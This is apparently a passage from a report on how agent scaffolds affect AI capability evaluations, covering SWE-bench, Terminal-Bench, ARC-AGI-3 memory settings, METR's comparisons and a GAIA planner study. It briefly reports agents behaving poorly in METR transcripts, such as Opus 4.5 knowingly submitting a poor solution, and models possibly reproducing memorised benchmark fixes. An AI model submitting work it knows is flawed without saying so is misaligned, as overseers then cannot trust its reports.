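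Schmid's scaffold keeps some of the old protections. It still cuts off long outputs, reports whether a command failed or timed out, blocks destructive actions and tracks slow processes. These are useful for almost any task done in a shell, which matches the prediction's second premise about the parts of a scaffold that remain. Schmid also kept a tool for viewing images, because a shell returns only text, and recommends a proper browser tool for work on web pages.

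### Two scaffolds, one model

As with Xiaomi's training results, high scores in a simple scaffold do not show that the elicitation gap has closed. We need results for one model in several scaffolds to show that.

In Guo and colleagues' survey, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores range from 33.6% in SWE-agent to 53.6% in PatchPilot, a scaffold that takes the model through a structured repair procedure. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, which share a row, range from 73.2% to 77.6%. The spread appears to have fallen from 20 points to 4.4.

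But both ranges include results from more than one model. The 33.6% comes from the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the other entries, where they specify a version, use the October 2024 update. Without the June result, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%, about as narrow as the later one. In the later range, the 73.2% is for Opus 4, while the 76.8% and 77.6% are for Opus 4.5. The two open scaffolds that ran Opus 4.5 were only 0.8 points apart, or four tasks out of 500.

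*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of a large gap between simple scaffolds and the best ones in late 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the paper's own simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use that model at the time scored 62.2%.

A fairer way to use the survey is to compare each model's score in *mini-swe-agent* with the best score listed for the same model in another scaffold:

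| Model | *mini-swe-agent* | Best other scaffold listed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% (Anthropic's own) | 10.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% (Anthropic's own) | 7.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% (SWE-agent with tools) | 5.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% (Anthropic's own) | 4.1 points |

The difference gets smaller with each model. The comparisons are not controlled, because the companies' scaffolds are secret and some runs used more reasoning than others. The last difference is also not far above the noise. With 500 tasks, a score near 77% has a standard error of about two points, and two teams running the same model in the same scaffold can get scores that far apart. For example, Guo and colleagues list Gemini 3 Pro at 74.2% in *mini-swe-agent*, two points below the 76.2% in Google's own scaffold, while Vals AI measured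 it at 76.4%, slightly above Google's figure.

This agrees with the convergence that UK AISI saw after the almost 40% advantage of late 2024. AISI also observed that, historically, even the strongest new model in a plain loop did not match the best agent of the previous generation. That no longer holds on this benchmark, where Opus 5 in *mini-swe-agent* scores far higher than any Opus 4 model listed by Vals AI or Guo and colleagues, whatever the scaffold.

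AISI left the cause of the convergence open. Later results help to tell whether scaffolds became less useful or the benchmark became saturated.

### A forecast of the gap

Pimpale and colleagues had in effect predicted that the gap would stay wide. They first fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its Elo rating, a measure of how often people prefer its answers to those of other chatbots. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from the Elo rating to the benchmark score. The "low-elicitation" forecast used results from 17 models in their simple scaffold, which had two command lines, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The "high-elicitation" forecast added the best results from public leaderboards.

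Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the January 2026 score on SWE-bench Verified would be 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score by late February was 80.9%, six points below the high forecast. The low forecast missed by about 23 points. Opus 4.5 had already reached 76.8% in a scaffold even simpler than the forecasters' own, and it still led the shell-only leaderboard when Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, looked at it in early 2026. The forecast gap between low and high elicitation was 33 points, but the actual gap was about four.

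They expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and agents in simple scaffolds to reach it in January 2028. Agents in simple scaffolds reached 90% at least sixteen months earlier than forecast.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that nearly all the data they fitted came from models that predated the rise of reasoning models. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the same work, adds that reinforcement learning on agentic tasks could make even the high forecast too low. Only the low forecast turned out to be too low, which is roughly what we would expect if training had taught models to do what the better scaffolds used to do for them.

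Another possibility is that developers put more effort into coding than into chat, so that a given Elo rating came to indicate more programming ability. That would explain why the low forecast was too low, but it should have raised the best agents' scores as well. The benchmark may have kept those scores down.

### How much of the narrowing is a ceiling effect?

Percentage points understate differences between scores near 100%, so log-odds are a fairer measure here too. The log-odds of a success rate p are

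L(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Suppose a better scaffold raises an older model from 40% to 70%, and another raises a newer model from 90% to 97%. The first gain is 30 points and the second is 7. In log-odds they are nearly equal:

L(0.70) − L(0.40) = 0.85 − (−0.41) ≈ 1.25

L(0.97) − L(0.90) = 3.48 − 2.20 ≈ 1.28

The first scaffold multiplies the odds of success by 3.5 and the second by about 3.6. The effect of scaffolding on the odds therefore did not shrink, even though the gain in percentage points was three quarters smaller with the second scaffold.

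For the four Claude models in the last table, the differences in log-odds are 0.45, 0.36, 0.27 and 0.25. The better scaffold's advantage shrinks by a bit less than half in log-odds, compared with more than 60% in percentage points, so the ceiling explains only part of the narrowing. The earlier gaps were also larger in log-odds. SWE-agent's seven-point lead over the bare shell in 2024 was 0.57, and the 29-point gap between Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold and the best public one was about 1.2.

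That calculation assumes that a perfect agent would score 100%, which is doubtful. OpenAI had experienced engineers audit 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features it didn't request. If no agent could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, below the high forecast of 87%.

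If we count only the other 418 tasks, the scaffold advantage grows instead of shrinking, from 0.62 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.98 for Opus 4.5. This is too pessimistic, because models do pass some of the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If we allow for 31 such successes, the advantage falls again, from 0.54 to 0.43. Whether the advantage shrinks or grows, and by how much, therefore depends on how many faulty tasks each model could pass, which nobody has published for these pairs of scaffolds.

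Harder tasks avoid this problem because scores on them are further from any ceiling. Vals AI separates out the 42 tasks that should take a person one to four hours. GPT-5.5 solved 50% of them in *mini-swe-agent*, 50% in OpenAI's Codex and 48% in a third scaffold, Factory. Opus 4.8 solved 74% in *mini-swe-agent* and 71% in Anthropic's Claude Code. So the more elaborate products had no advantage, even though scores had plenty of room to rise. However, each of these differences is one task at most, and the budgets were unequal. Over the whole benchmark, Opus 4.8 cost $1.92 per task in *mini-swe-agent* and $0.67 in Claude Code. METR has compared Codex and Claude Code with its own scaffolds on time horizons, which is a better test of whether models need their makers' software.

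### When the model remembers the answer

SWE-bench's tasks come from public software projects, so their solutions may be in a model's training data. OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than the task's identification number.

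Contamination would make scaffolds look less useful than they are. SWE-agent's search commands helped a model find the faulty code, but a model that remembers which file the developers changed doesn't need that help. The gap between a plain shell and a good scaffold could therefore disappear on SWE-bench Verified but remain on unfamiliar code.

This matters most for the latest scores. A score of 97.0% means that Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's engineers found faulty. It may have remembered the fixes, or it may have become very good at guessing what the hidden tests required. Either way, the last fifteen points or so of the rise in *mini-swe-agent* scores are weak evidence of how well a model can use a shell on new work. The earlier rise, from 53% to 77%, is less suspect but could also be affected.

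There is also less reason now to build a better scaffold for this benchmark, because OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and Vals AI no longer runs new models on it. When Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they expected a gap of only 11 points between low and high elicitation. They attributed this to far fewer people having tried to raise the score. A small gap between published results can therefore mean that little effort has gone into elicitation.

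### Harder and newer tests

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a newer benchmark of varied tasks at the command line, scaffolds still make a large difference. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds. The gap between a model's best and worst results had a median of 13.6 points and was at least 10 points for 14 of the 20 models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in Meta-Harness, a scaffold from research on automated scaffold design. That is a difference of 0.85 in log-odds, nearly twice the largest difference in the table of Claude models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores ranged from 59.4% to 80.2%.

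The plain shell did not do especially well here either. GPT-5 solved 33.9% of the tasks in *mini-swe-agent*, its lowest score, and 49.6% in Codex. If agentic training had made the scaffold unimportant for coding in general, this gap should have been much smaller.

These figures probably exaggerate what a tester would gain from a better scaffold. The gap between the best and worst entries tends to grow with the number of entries, and it includes scaffolds that were poor. Teams trying to win a leaderboard may also have tuned their scaffolds to these particular tasks. Still, most of the scores are too low for a ceiling effect to matter, and the differences are well above the usual standard errors.

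Guo and colleagues connect the differences with how scaffolds present the terminal, manage the context, recover from errors and decide when to stop. Special commands also seem to have little to do with them. With Opus 4.6, Meta-Harness gave the model a median of 755,000 tokens to read per attempt and ran out of time on 7.9% of attempts. Another scaffold, Terminus 2, gave it 79,000, ran out of time on 18.2% and scored 62.9%. Memory and budgets may now account for some of the gap that tools used to explain.

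A small experiment with more recent models points the other way. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research centre imec, tested two open models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi, using each scaffold's default settings. The models attempted 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommends as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 32 or 33 tasks in each scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B solved 28 in Pi, 31 in Codex and 33 in Claude Code. The models solved only about half the tasks, so a ceiling effect cannot explain why the results are so close.

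With only 64 tasks, though, the experiment could easily miss a difference of ten points. imec also excluded runs in which agents using Pi got stuck repeating themselves, which hides any advantage of a scaffold that prevents such loops. All three scaffolds were popular general products, so the comparison doesn't show how much a specialised one could add. The choice of scaffold mattered more for cost. Running GLM-5.3-Flash on the whole set cost about $23 in computing time with Codex and about $45 with each of the others.

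Outside coding, the shell is often the wrong tool. On WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on realistic websites, Guo and colleagues list Gemini 3 Pro at 51.2% in a standard browser scaffold and 71.6% in a specialised one, OpAgent. An agent on a website has to work out what is on the page, click the right element and notice whether anything changed. A tester can now reasonably leave out special commands for editing code, but would be unwise to assume that agents can also do without special tools for using a browser.

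## Whether a model needs the scaffold it was trained in

On Terminal-Bench, memory and budgets seemed to account for some of the gaps that special tools used to explain, but leaderboard entries differ in too many ways to confirm this. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, allows a cleaner comparison because several OpenAI models have played it in two setups that differ mainly in what the model can remember. Their scores differed widely between the two setups. But METR ran two models in the scaffolds their makers had built for them and found no clear benefit. Both results bear on the prediction's third premise, that a plain agent loop comes close to a model's best performance.

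### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general reasoning, released the benchmark in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, and has to find out by experiment. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. There are 135 games, of which 25 are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 others, the semi-private set, and keeps the rest for a competition.

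The score is based on the ratio of the number of actions a good human player needs, playing the game for the first time, to the number the model needs. ARC Prize squares this ratio, so a model that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 gets a quarter of the credit for that level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level. A model that keeps rediscovering the same rule therefore loses credit quickly, even if it would eventually have won. When the benchmark came out, the best model scored 0.5%.

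### What the model forgets

Reasoning models write private reasoning before they reply. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol lost that reasoning after every move in ARC Prize's standard setup.

Suppose the model works out at turn 10 that a key rotates the blue piece and that touching the border takes away a life. It replies with that key press and a brief note. The scaffold makes the move, adds the reply and the new grid to the history, and deletes the private reasoning. At turn 11 the model can see which key it pressed and how the board changed, but it no longer has the theory behind the move unless it put that in the note. So it has to work the game out again before every action.

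The scaffold also drops the oldest messages once the text passes 175,000 characters. A grid takes at least 4,096 characters, one for each cell, so at most about 42 screens fit. One level in the public games takes a good player about 50 actions, so a model playing it equally well would no longer be able to see the start of the level by the time it reached the end.

OpenAI changed both of these things. It kept the model's private reasoning in the history from one turn to the next, which is called *retained reasoning*, and it used compaction instead of cutting off the oldest messages. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol spent less time thinking before each action, followed more coherent strategies and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup, it finished all six levels. OpenAI also set the limit at 175,000 tokens instead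 of 175,000 characters, but extra room doesn't explain the results, because the grids use about one token per character and the two windows were nearly the same size.

GPT-5.6 Sol could have avoided part of the problem by writing fuller notes in its visible replies, which the standard setup keeps until the scaffold cuts off the oldest history. It wrote only brief ones. The low score therefore reflects the model's failure to adapt as well as the scaffold's deletion of useful information.

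### The paired scores

The figures that circulated for GPT-5.6 Sol were 7.8% in the standard setup, on the semi-private games, and 38.3% with the two settings, on the public games. On the public games, the model scored 13.3% in the standard setup. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, gives the same figure. Better memory therefore roughly tripled the score, rather than multiplying it by almost five as the circulated figures suggest.

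The difference between the sets is hard to correct for because ARC Prize has described it in opposite ways. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the public games materially easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize says in its current testing policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones.

GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores in both setups on the same semi-private games. The second setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps reasoning between requests and uses compaction. "Effort" is a setting for how much private reasoning the model does.

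| Effort | Score, standard setup | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard setup | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

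The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results from each setup, achieved at different levels of effort. The gap is 36 points when both setups use maximum effort and 45 points when both use high effort.

Better elicitation saved money here, although it usually costs more. The run with better memory cost a third less at maximum effort and less than half as much at high effort. On the games Astra solved in both setups, including public ones, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished in under a third of the time.

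The bottom row casts doubt on the simplest explanation, that the adapter helps by retaining the model's private reasoning. With effort set to "none", the model should produce no private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still added 61 points. Most of that gain presumably came from compaction or some other difference in how the two setups handle history. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol emphasizes lost reasoning, but for Astra the lost history may matter at least as much.

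It is also odd that Astra did worse in the standard setup with a little reasoning than with none. Perhaps at low effort it put its conclusions in the private reasoning, which the scaffold deleted, while with no reasoning it had to put them in the reply. This is a guess, and part of the difference could be luck, because ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once.

The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed the same pattern. It scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), Mowshowitz gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard setup, the highest of these standard scores.

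ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with one figure per model, lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% without naming the setup. The same table gives the adapter scores for OpenAI's two Astra models, so the 97.72% is probably an adapter score too. If so, Claude also gains about 19 points from the memory features its developer designed.

In that column, the score rises from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but both the model and the setup changed. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, made this comparison. On the same games in the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

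ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the standard setup now uses a new prompt, which explicitly invites models to carry notes forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, so part of the early rise in scores may be due to clearer instructions.

These results are a problem for the third premise. Both setups are plain agent loops, with no added tools and no imposed plan. A tester could accurately describe either as a simple scaffold, yet the choice between them changes Astra's score by at least 36 points. As predicted, a plain loop comes close to the model's best here, but only the version with good memory does. The gap also hasn't clearly closed as models improved. It was 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, 36 for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort and 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose adapter score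 was already at the maximum.

Newer models perform better without the adapter than older ones do. ARC Prize examined the notes Astra carried forward and found a compact notation for objects, rules and unfinished plans, much denser than other models' notes. Astra seems to have learned in training to use these notes, which are the only way to carry information forward in the standard setup.

It may also have been trained on this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls targeted training a plausible reason for an earlier jump, when Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. *Schema* (2026) notes that models whose training data ended before the benchmark's release have scored at most 30% in the standard setup.

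### One setup for all, or each model's own

ARC Prize chose a common setup because it wants to measure a model's general intelligence rather than the human ingenuity in the software around it. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways in which that ingenuity can inflate a score. First, a developer who knows the public games can build their solutions into a scaffold. ARC Prize demonstrated this by publishing a scaffold that replays human moves and scores 100% on the public set. Second, a developer can build in strategies for this type of game, or train a model on thousands of imitation games, which helps on new ARC games but nowhere else. The human testers had no such preparation and no external tools. ARC Prize argues that if every model gets the same prompt and no tools, differences in score reflect the models.

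OpenAI bases its argument on how it trains and deploys its models. They reason privately, keep that reasoning in the conversation and continue from a summary when the conversation gets too long. ChatGPT and Codex also work this way, so a test that removes these features measures a configuration that hardly anyone uses. OpenAI says this was not the first time it had traced a surprisingly low score on a public benchmark to a generic scaffold that dropped the reasoning.

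OpenAI had an interest in the outcome and looked for an explanation because the score was low, whereas companies rarely investigate scores that are too high. But the settings existed before the test and contain nothing about the games.

The comparison with people also favours OpenAI more than ARC Prize's argument allows. Human players had no notepad, but at move 11 they remembered what they had been thinking at move 10. A setup that erases a model's thoughts between moves takes that memory away. ARC Prize replies that the standard setup provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down, and that a future general intelligence should manage under those conditions. That is a reasonable standard for general intelligence, but it is the wrong condition for testing what a model can do for someone who simply uses the maker's settings.

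François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepted part of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out any scaffold that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He allowed general-purpose settings if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every customer can use them. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue" but thought this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups.

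### Help that knows the game

Chollet's line separates memory settings from a scaffold full of puzzle strategies, but much of what people build falls between the two. The public games show how much each kind of help can add, because four setups have now run GPT-5.6 Sol on them:

| Setup | What it adds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Visible replies and recent history | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
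| Codex | A shell, code and files | 73.7% |
| Schema | A fixed method for learning the rules of a game | 95.4% |

The Codex result comes from the developer Jeremy Berman, whose scores appear in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026). Berman also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, where it scored 96.2%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model a verified score of 30.16% in the standard setup. However, ARC Prize tested it only at high effort and on the official leaderboard's games, so comparing these two scores has the same problem as comparing 7.8% with 38.3%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score in a minimal scaffold that users of the Strands toolkit run in ordinary products.

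Schema, the scaffold that Zeng and colleagues built, makes the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. In one game, Claude Opus 4.8 revised its program to identify the piece in play, which improved its predictions for the current level. But the revised program reproduced only 65.2% of the earlier history, down from 97.7%. With the check in place, the model couldn't keep a revision that contradicted what it had already seen, and its final program reproduced 99.6%. The tested program also serves as a memory of what the model learned during the run.

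The steps in the table are not strictly comparable, because different people ran them at different levels of effort and only ARC Prize's own standard run is verified. Schema's score is also somewhat inflated, since Zeng and colleagues reran the weaker games at higher effort and kept the better result. Even so, access to code seems to have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score at least as much as retained reasoning and compaction did. GPT-6 Astra then scored 98% or more on the semi-private games at nearly every level of effort with memory alone. Within about two months, a new model had made the code tools almost unnecessary for this benchmark, while good memory still added dozens of points. That fits the first two premises quite well, since the model acquired the skill in training and needed the scaffold only for a generic function.

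A scaffold can also greatly improve a model's score on one game and make no difference on another. Before the release, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then tested these scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. With a scaffold from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

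Neither of these two games was among the three the scaffolds had targeted, though The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* presents one as known and the other as unfamiliar. The Duke scaffold therefore carried over fully to one new game and not at all to the other. ARC Prize concludes that scaffolds built on familiar games don't transfer to unfamiliar ones. This pair is a poor example of that, though ARC Prize's wider results may support it, since they show a sharp split between games. Testers can learn little about a scaffold's benefit on any single task from its average benefit, which is a problem because a dangerous ability may depend on just one task.

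### How a model comes to fit its scaffold

OpenAI's defence raises the broader possibility that agentic training fits a model to the scaffold used in training. If that scaffold always keeps the private reasoning, training doesn't reward the model for copying its conclusions into the visible reply, so the model may not learn to do so. If the scaffold always offers a certain editing tool, the model gets a lot of practice with that tool. The developer may then improve the scaffold to suit the model and train the next model in the improved version. After several rounds, model and scaffold could fit each other so closely that tests in a neutral scaffold would badly understate the model's capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues similarly speculated that companies might improve models and scaffolds together.

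ARC-AGI-3 can't show how strong this effect is, because anyone would play worse if their memory were wiped after each move, however they had learned to play. To separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of information, a tester has to give the model roughly the same information in a familiar scaffold and an unfamiliar one.

METR did something close to this in February 2026. It had already measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in its own general scaffolds, and it measured them again in Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. Both products give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do and tell it to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Claude Code can also start more copies of the model to search through code or plan the next steps.

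METR estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means resampling the results at random many times and recalculating the time horizons each time. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the plain loop in 50.7% of the samples, so neither scaffold had a clear advantage. For GPT-5, Codex beat the plain loop in only 14.5% of the samples. If anything, GPT-5 did worse in its maker's scaffold, though the difference was not statistically significant.

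Only the first of these comparisons involves a plain loop. METR ran GPT-5 in Triframe, which consults an advisor and calls the model several times to propose actions and several more times to rate them. Codex is simpler than Triframe. The GPT-5 result is therefore evidence against a large benefit from the maker's tuning, but it doesn't show that a plain loop is enough for GPT-5. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in the plain loop, while Opus 4.5 did better in the loop. METR therefore compared each maker's scaffold with whichever of its own two had worked better for that model.

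The transcripts suggest why the makers' scaffolds gained so little. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex wrote a short report and offered to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR wonders whether the model avoids unticking items on a list. In several runs of another task, which limited the number of queries, Opus 4.5 used most of them in an automated script that didn't print the answers.

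METR describes these as impressions, and it didn't count how often the plain loop produced similar mistakes. But joint tuning could plausibly explain the first. OpenAI and Anthropic tuned these products for people who check on the work and answer questions. Nobody answers questions during an evaluation, so a habit that helps a customer can make an agent fail the task. A close fit between model and scaffold helps only when the test resembles the work they were tuned for.

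METR's result has limits. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI tuned for Codex, might use that scaffold much better than GPT-5 does. METR doubted that it would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still matter to a safety tester. METR had also adapted Claude Code and Codex to its own infrastructure, and thought that prompts that better discouraged giving up early could improve results moderately. A larger token budget for Claude Code hardly changed the estimate. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had shown no major gains either, so the finding doesn't depend on only two models.

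Other evidence on familiarity is mixed, possibly because the models differed in size. Shibaev and colleagues tested a small model trained on SWE-agent runs, and it put agent markup into its code when it had to work without the scaffold. The much larger Kimi model in Mehta and colleagues' study improved in scaffolds it had never trained in, and imec's two open models did about equally well in three products. Large models seem able to work in an unfamiliar scaffold as long as it gives them what they need.

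### Can both results be right?

The ARC Prize and METR results may differ because removing state that a model relies on hurts performance far more than extra features help. METR would then have seen no difference because all its scaffolds kept the essentials, while ARC Prize's standard setup removed one of them. Neither group has tested this explanation.

The explanation holds only if METR's own scaffolds kept the models' private reasoning between steps, which METR's write-up doesn't discuss. It also doesn't easily account for GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public games, where better memory added 25 points and the extra features in Codex added another 35.

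That second problem largely disappears because METR's scaffolds all let the agent run commands and write files. The products added to-do lists, longer prompts and, in one case, helper agents. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, moving to Codex gave the model its first access to code. A better version of the claim is therefore that lacking a basic function, such as memory or a computer, can greatly reduce performance, while refinements to functions the agent already has help much less. This agrees with the guess in *Harness Engineering* that the first few parts of a scaffold matter most.

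The tasks also differ in a way that would make memory matter less to METR's results, even if some of its scaffolds did discard reasoning. An agent repairing a program leaves most of its progress in the files, so if it forgets what it was doing, it can reread the code and rerun the tests. In an ARC game, the screen shows where the pieces are but not what the player has learned about them, and any new experiment uses up actions. The game results may therefore apply better to tasks where the environment doesn't record what the agent has learned, such as probing an unfamiliar network, than to ordinary software work.

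ARC's scoring adds to the contrast because a modest loss of efficiency can lower the score sharply. A model that finished every level with 1.6 times as many actions as the human baseline would score about 38%, and one that needed 2.7 times as many would score about 13%. METR's time horizons count only whether the agent succeeds within its budget. This difference can't explain the whole contrast, since GPT-5.6 Sol also completed new levels when it had better memory, but it means that a drop in ARC score and a drop in time horizon don't measure the same loss.

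An earlier result on Terminal-Bench 2.0 still doesn't fit METR's finding. GPT-5 scored almost 16 points higher in Codex than in *mini-swe-agent*, although both let it run commands. *mini-swe-agent* may have dropped reasoning that Codex kept, a fault OpenAI says it has found in other tests, or it may have handled long-running commands badly. The published scores can't show which explanation is right, or whether METR's finding still holds for the models of late 2026, which have had another year of training in their makers' scaffolds and may depend on them more than Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did.

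For a tester, the standard-setup score of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of what METR calls a spurious failure. The gap was large, and closing it took only two settings that work for any task, but the cause was hard to detect. Testers can't tell from a score of 7.8% that the model has forgotten its own reasoning, and transcripts of a model that thinks for a long time and makes little progress look much like those of a model that can't do the task. OpenAI's researchers at first noticed only that the model "didn't appear too bright". They found the cause because they knew how the company had trained it. Outside testers have less information. They can pass the private reasoning back through the developer's interface, but they can't read it, and if the interface doesn't offer that option, they can't replace it with scaffold engineering.

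## Planning and control supplied from outside

METR found no clear benefit from the to-do lists and helper agents in Claude Code and Codex, but it compared whole products, so it couldn't tell what any single planning aid contributed. Other researchers have added planners, checkers or scripted rules to an agent and measured the change. Their results are relevant to the prediction's first premise because agentic training is supposed to teach models to plan and recover from errors.

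A *planner* is a separate call to a model, usually without tools, that writes out the steps before the work begins. The plan gives the agent an overall aim to return to when an early idea fails. A *rater* is another call that checks a proposed answer and either accepts it or sends it back, so an agent that stopped too early can try again. A *scripted controller* is ordinary code that applies a fixed rule, such as restarting a game after a loss.

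The planner and the rater are often the same model as the one doing the work. If that model can write a good plan when prompted, it could also write one unprompted, and rewarding successful runs should teach it to. Reasoning models already plan in private before they act. Dividing the work can also hurt performance, because a planner without tools has to plan before it has seen anything, and details can get lost between one role and the next. A strong model might therefore stop needing a separate planner, and might even do worse with one.

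Some outside help contains information that the model lacks. The engineer at Anthropic who split long coding jobs between a planner, a generator and an evaluator first had to write criteria the evaluator could use to grade whether a design was good. The criteria reflect a person's taste, which a model would not learn from training on test results. This matters less for most of the experiments below, because their tasks have a right answer.

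### Three scaffolds, five models

The most direct test is *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, which the independent researcher Jason Starace published in June 2026 after preregistering his hypotheses and analysis. GAIA's questions have short answers that a program can check, but finding them takes web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5. He used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2, with three attempts at each. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

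The baseline was a plain loop. In the "planner-actor-rater" scaffold, a planner without tools writes a short list of steps, an actor uses tools to carry them out, and a rater judges the answer without knowing the correct one. If the rater rejects the actor's answer, the planner revises the plan and the cycle repeats. In the "planner-then-executor" scaffold, the model writes one plan and then follows it, with no rater and no planned revision.

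A software fault complicates the results. When a Claude model tried to open a web page whose address was no longer in its context window, Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the company's own software library did not recognise, and the run ended. This happened in 314 runs, all of them with Claude models in the two scaffolds that had a planner. Starace therefore analysed the data both with these runs counted as wrong answers and with them left out. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points:

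| Model | Level 1, faulty runs counted as wrong | Level 1, faulty runs left out | Level 2, faulty runs counted as wrong | Level 2, faulty runs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 would have smaller elicitation gaps than Sonnet and Haiku. A regression on all the runs showed that scaffolds help some models more than others (p < 0.0001), but not in the predicted pattern. The planner-actor-rater scaffold multiplied Opus's odds of success by 3.3, Haiku's by 1.9 and GPT-5.5's by 1.2 when faulty runs were excluded. Starace rejected the prediction and concluded that the elicitation gap is "not guaranteed to shrink as models improve".

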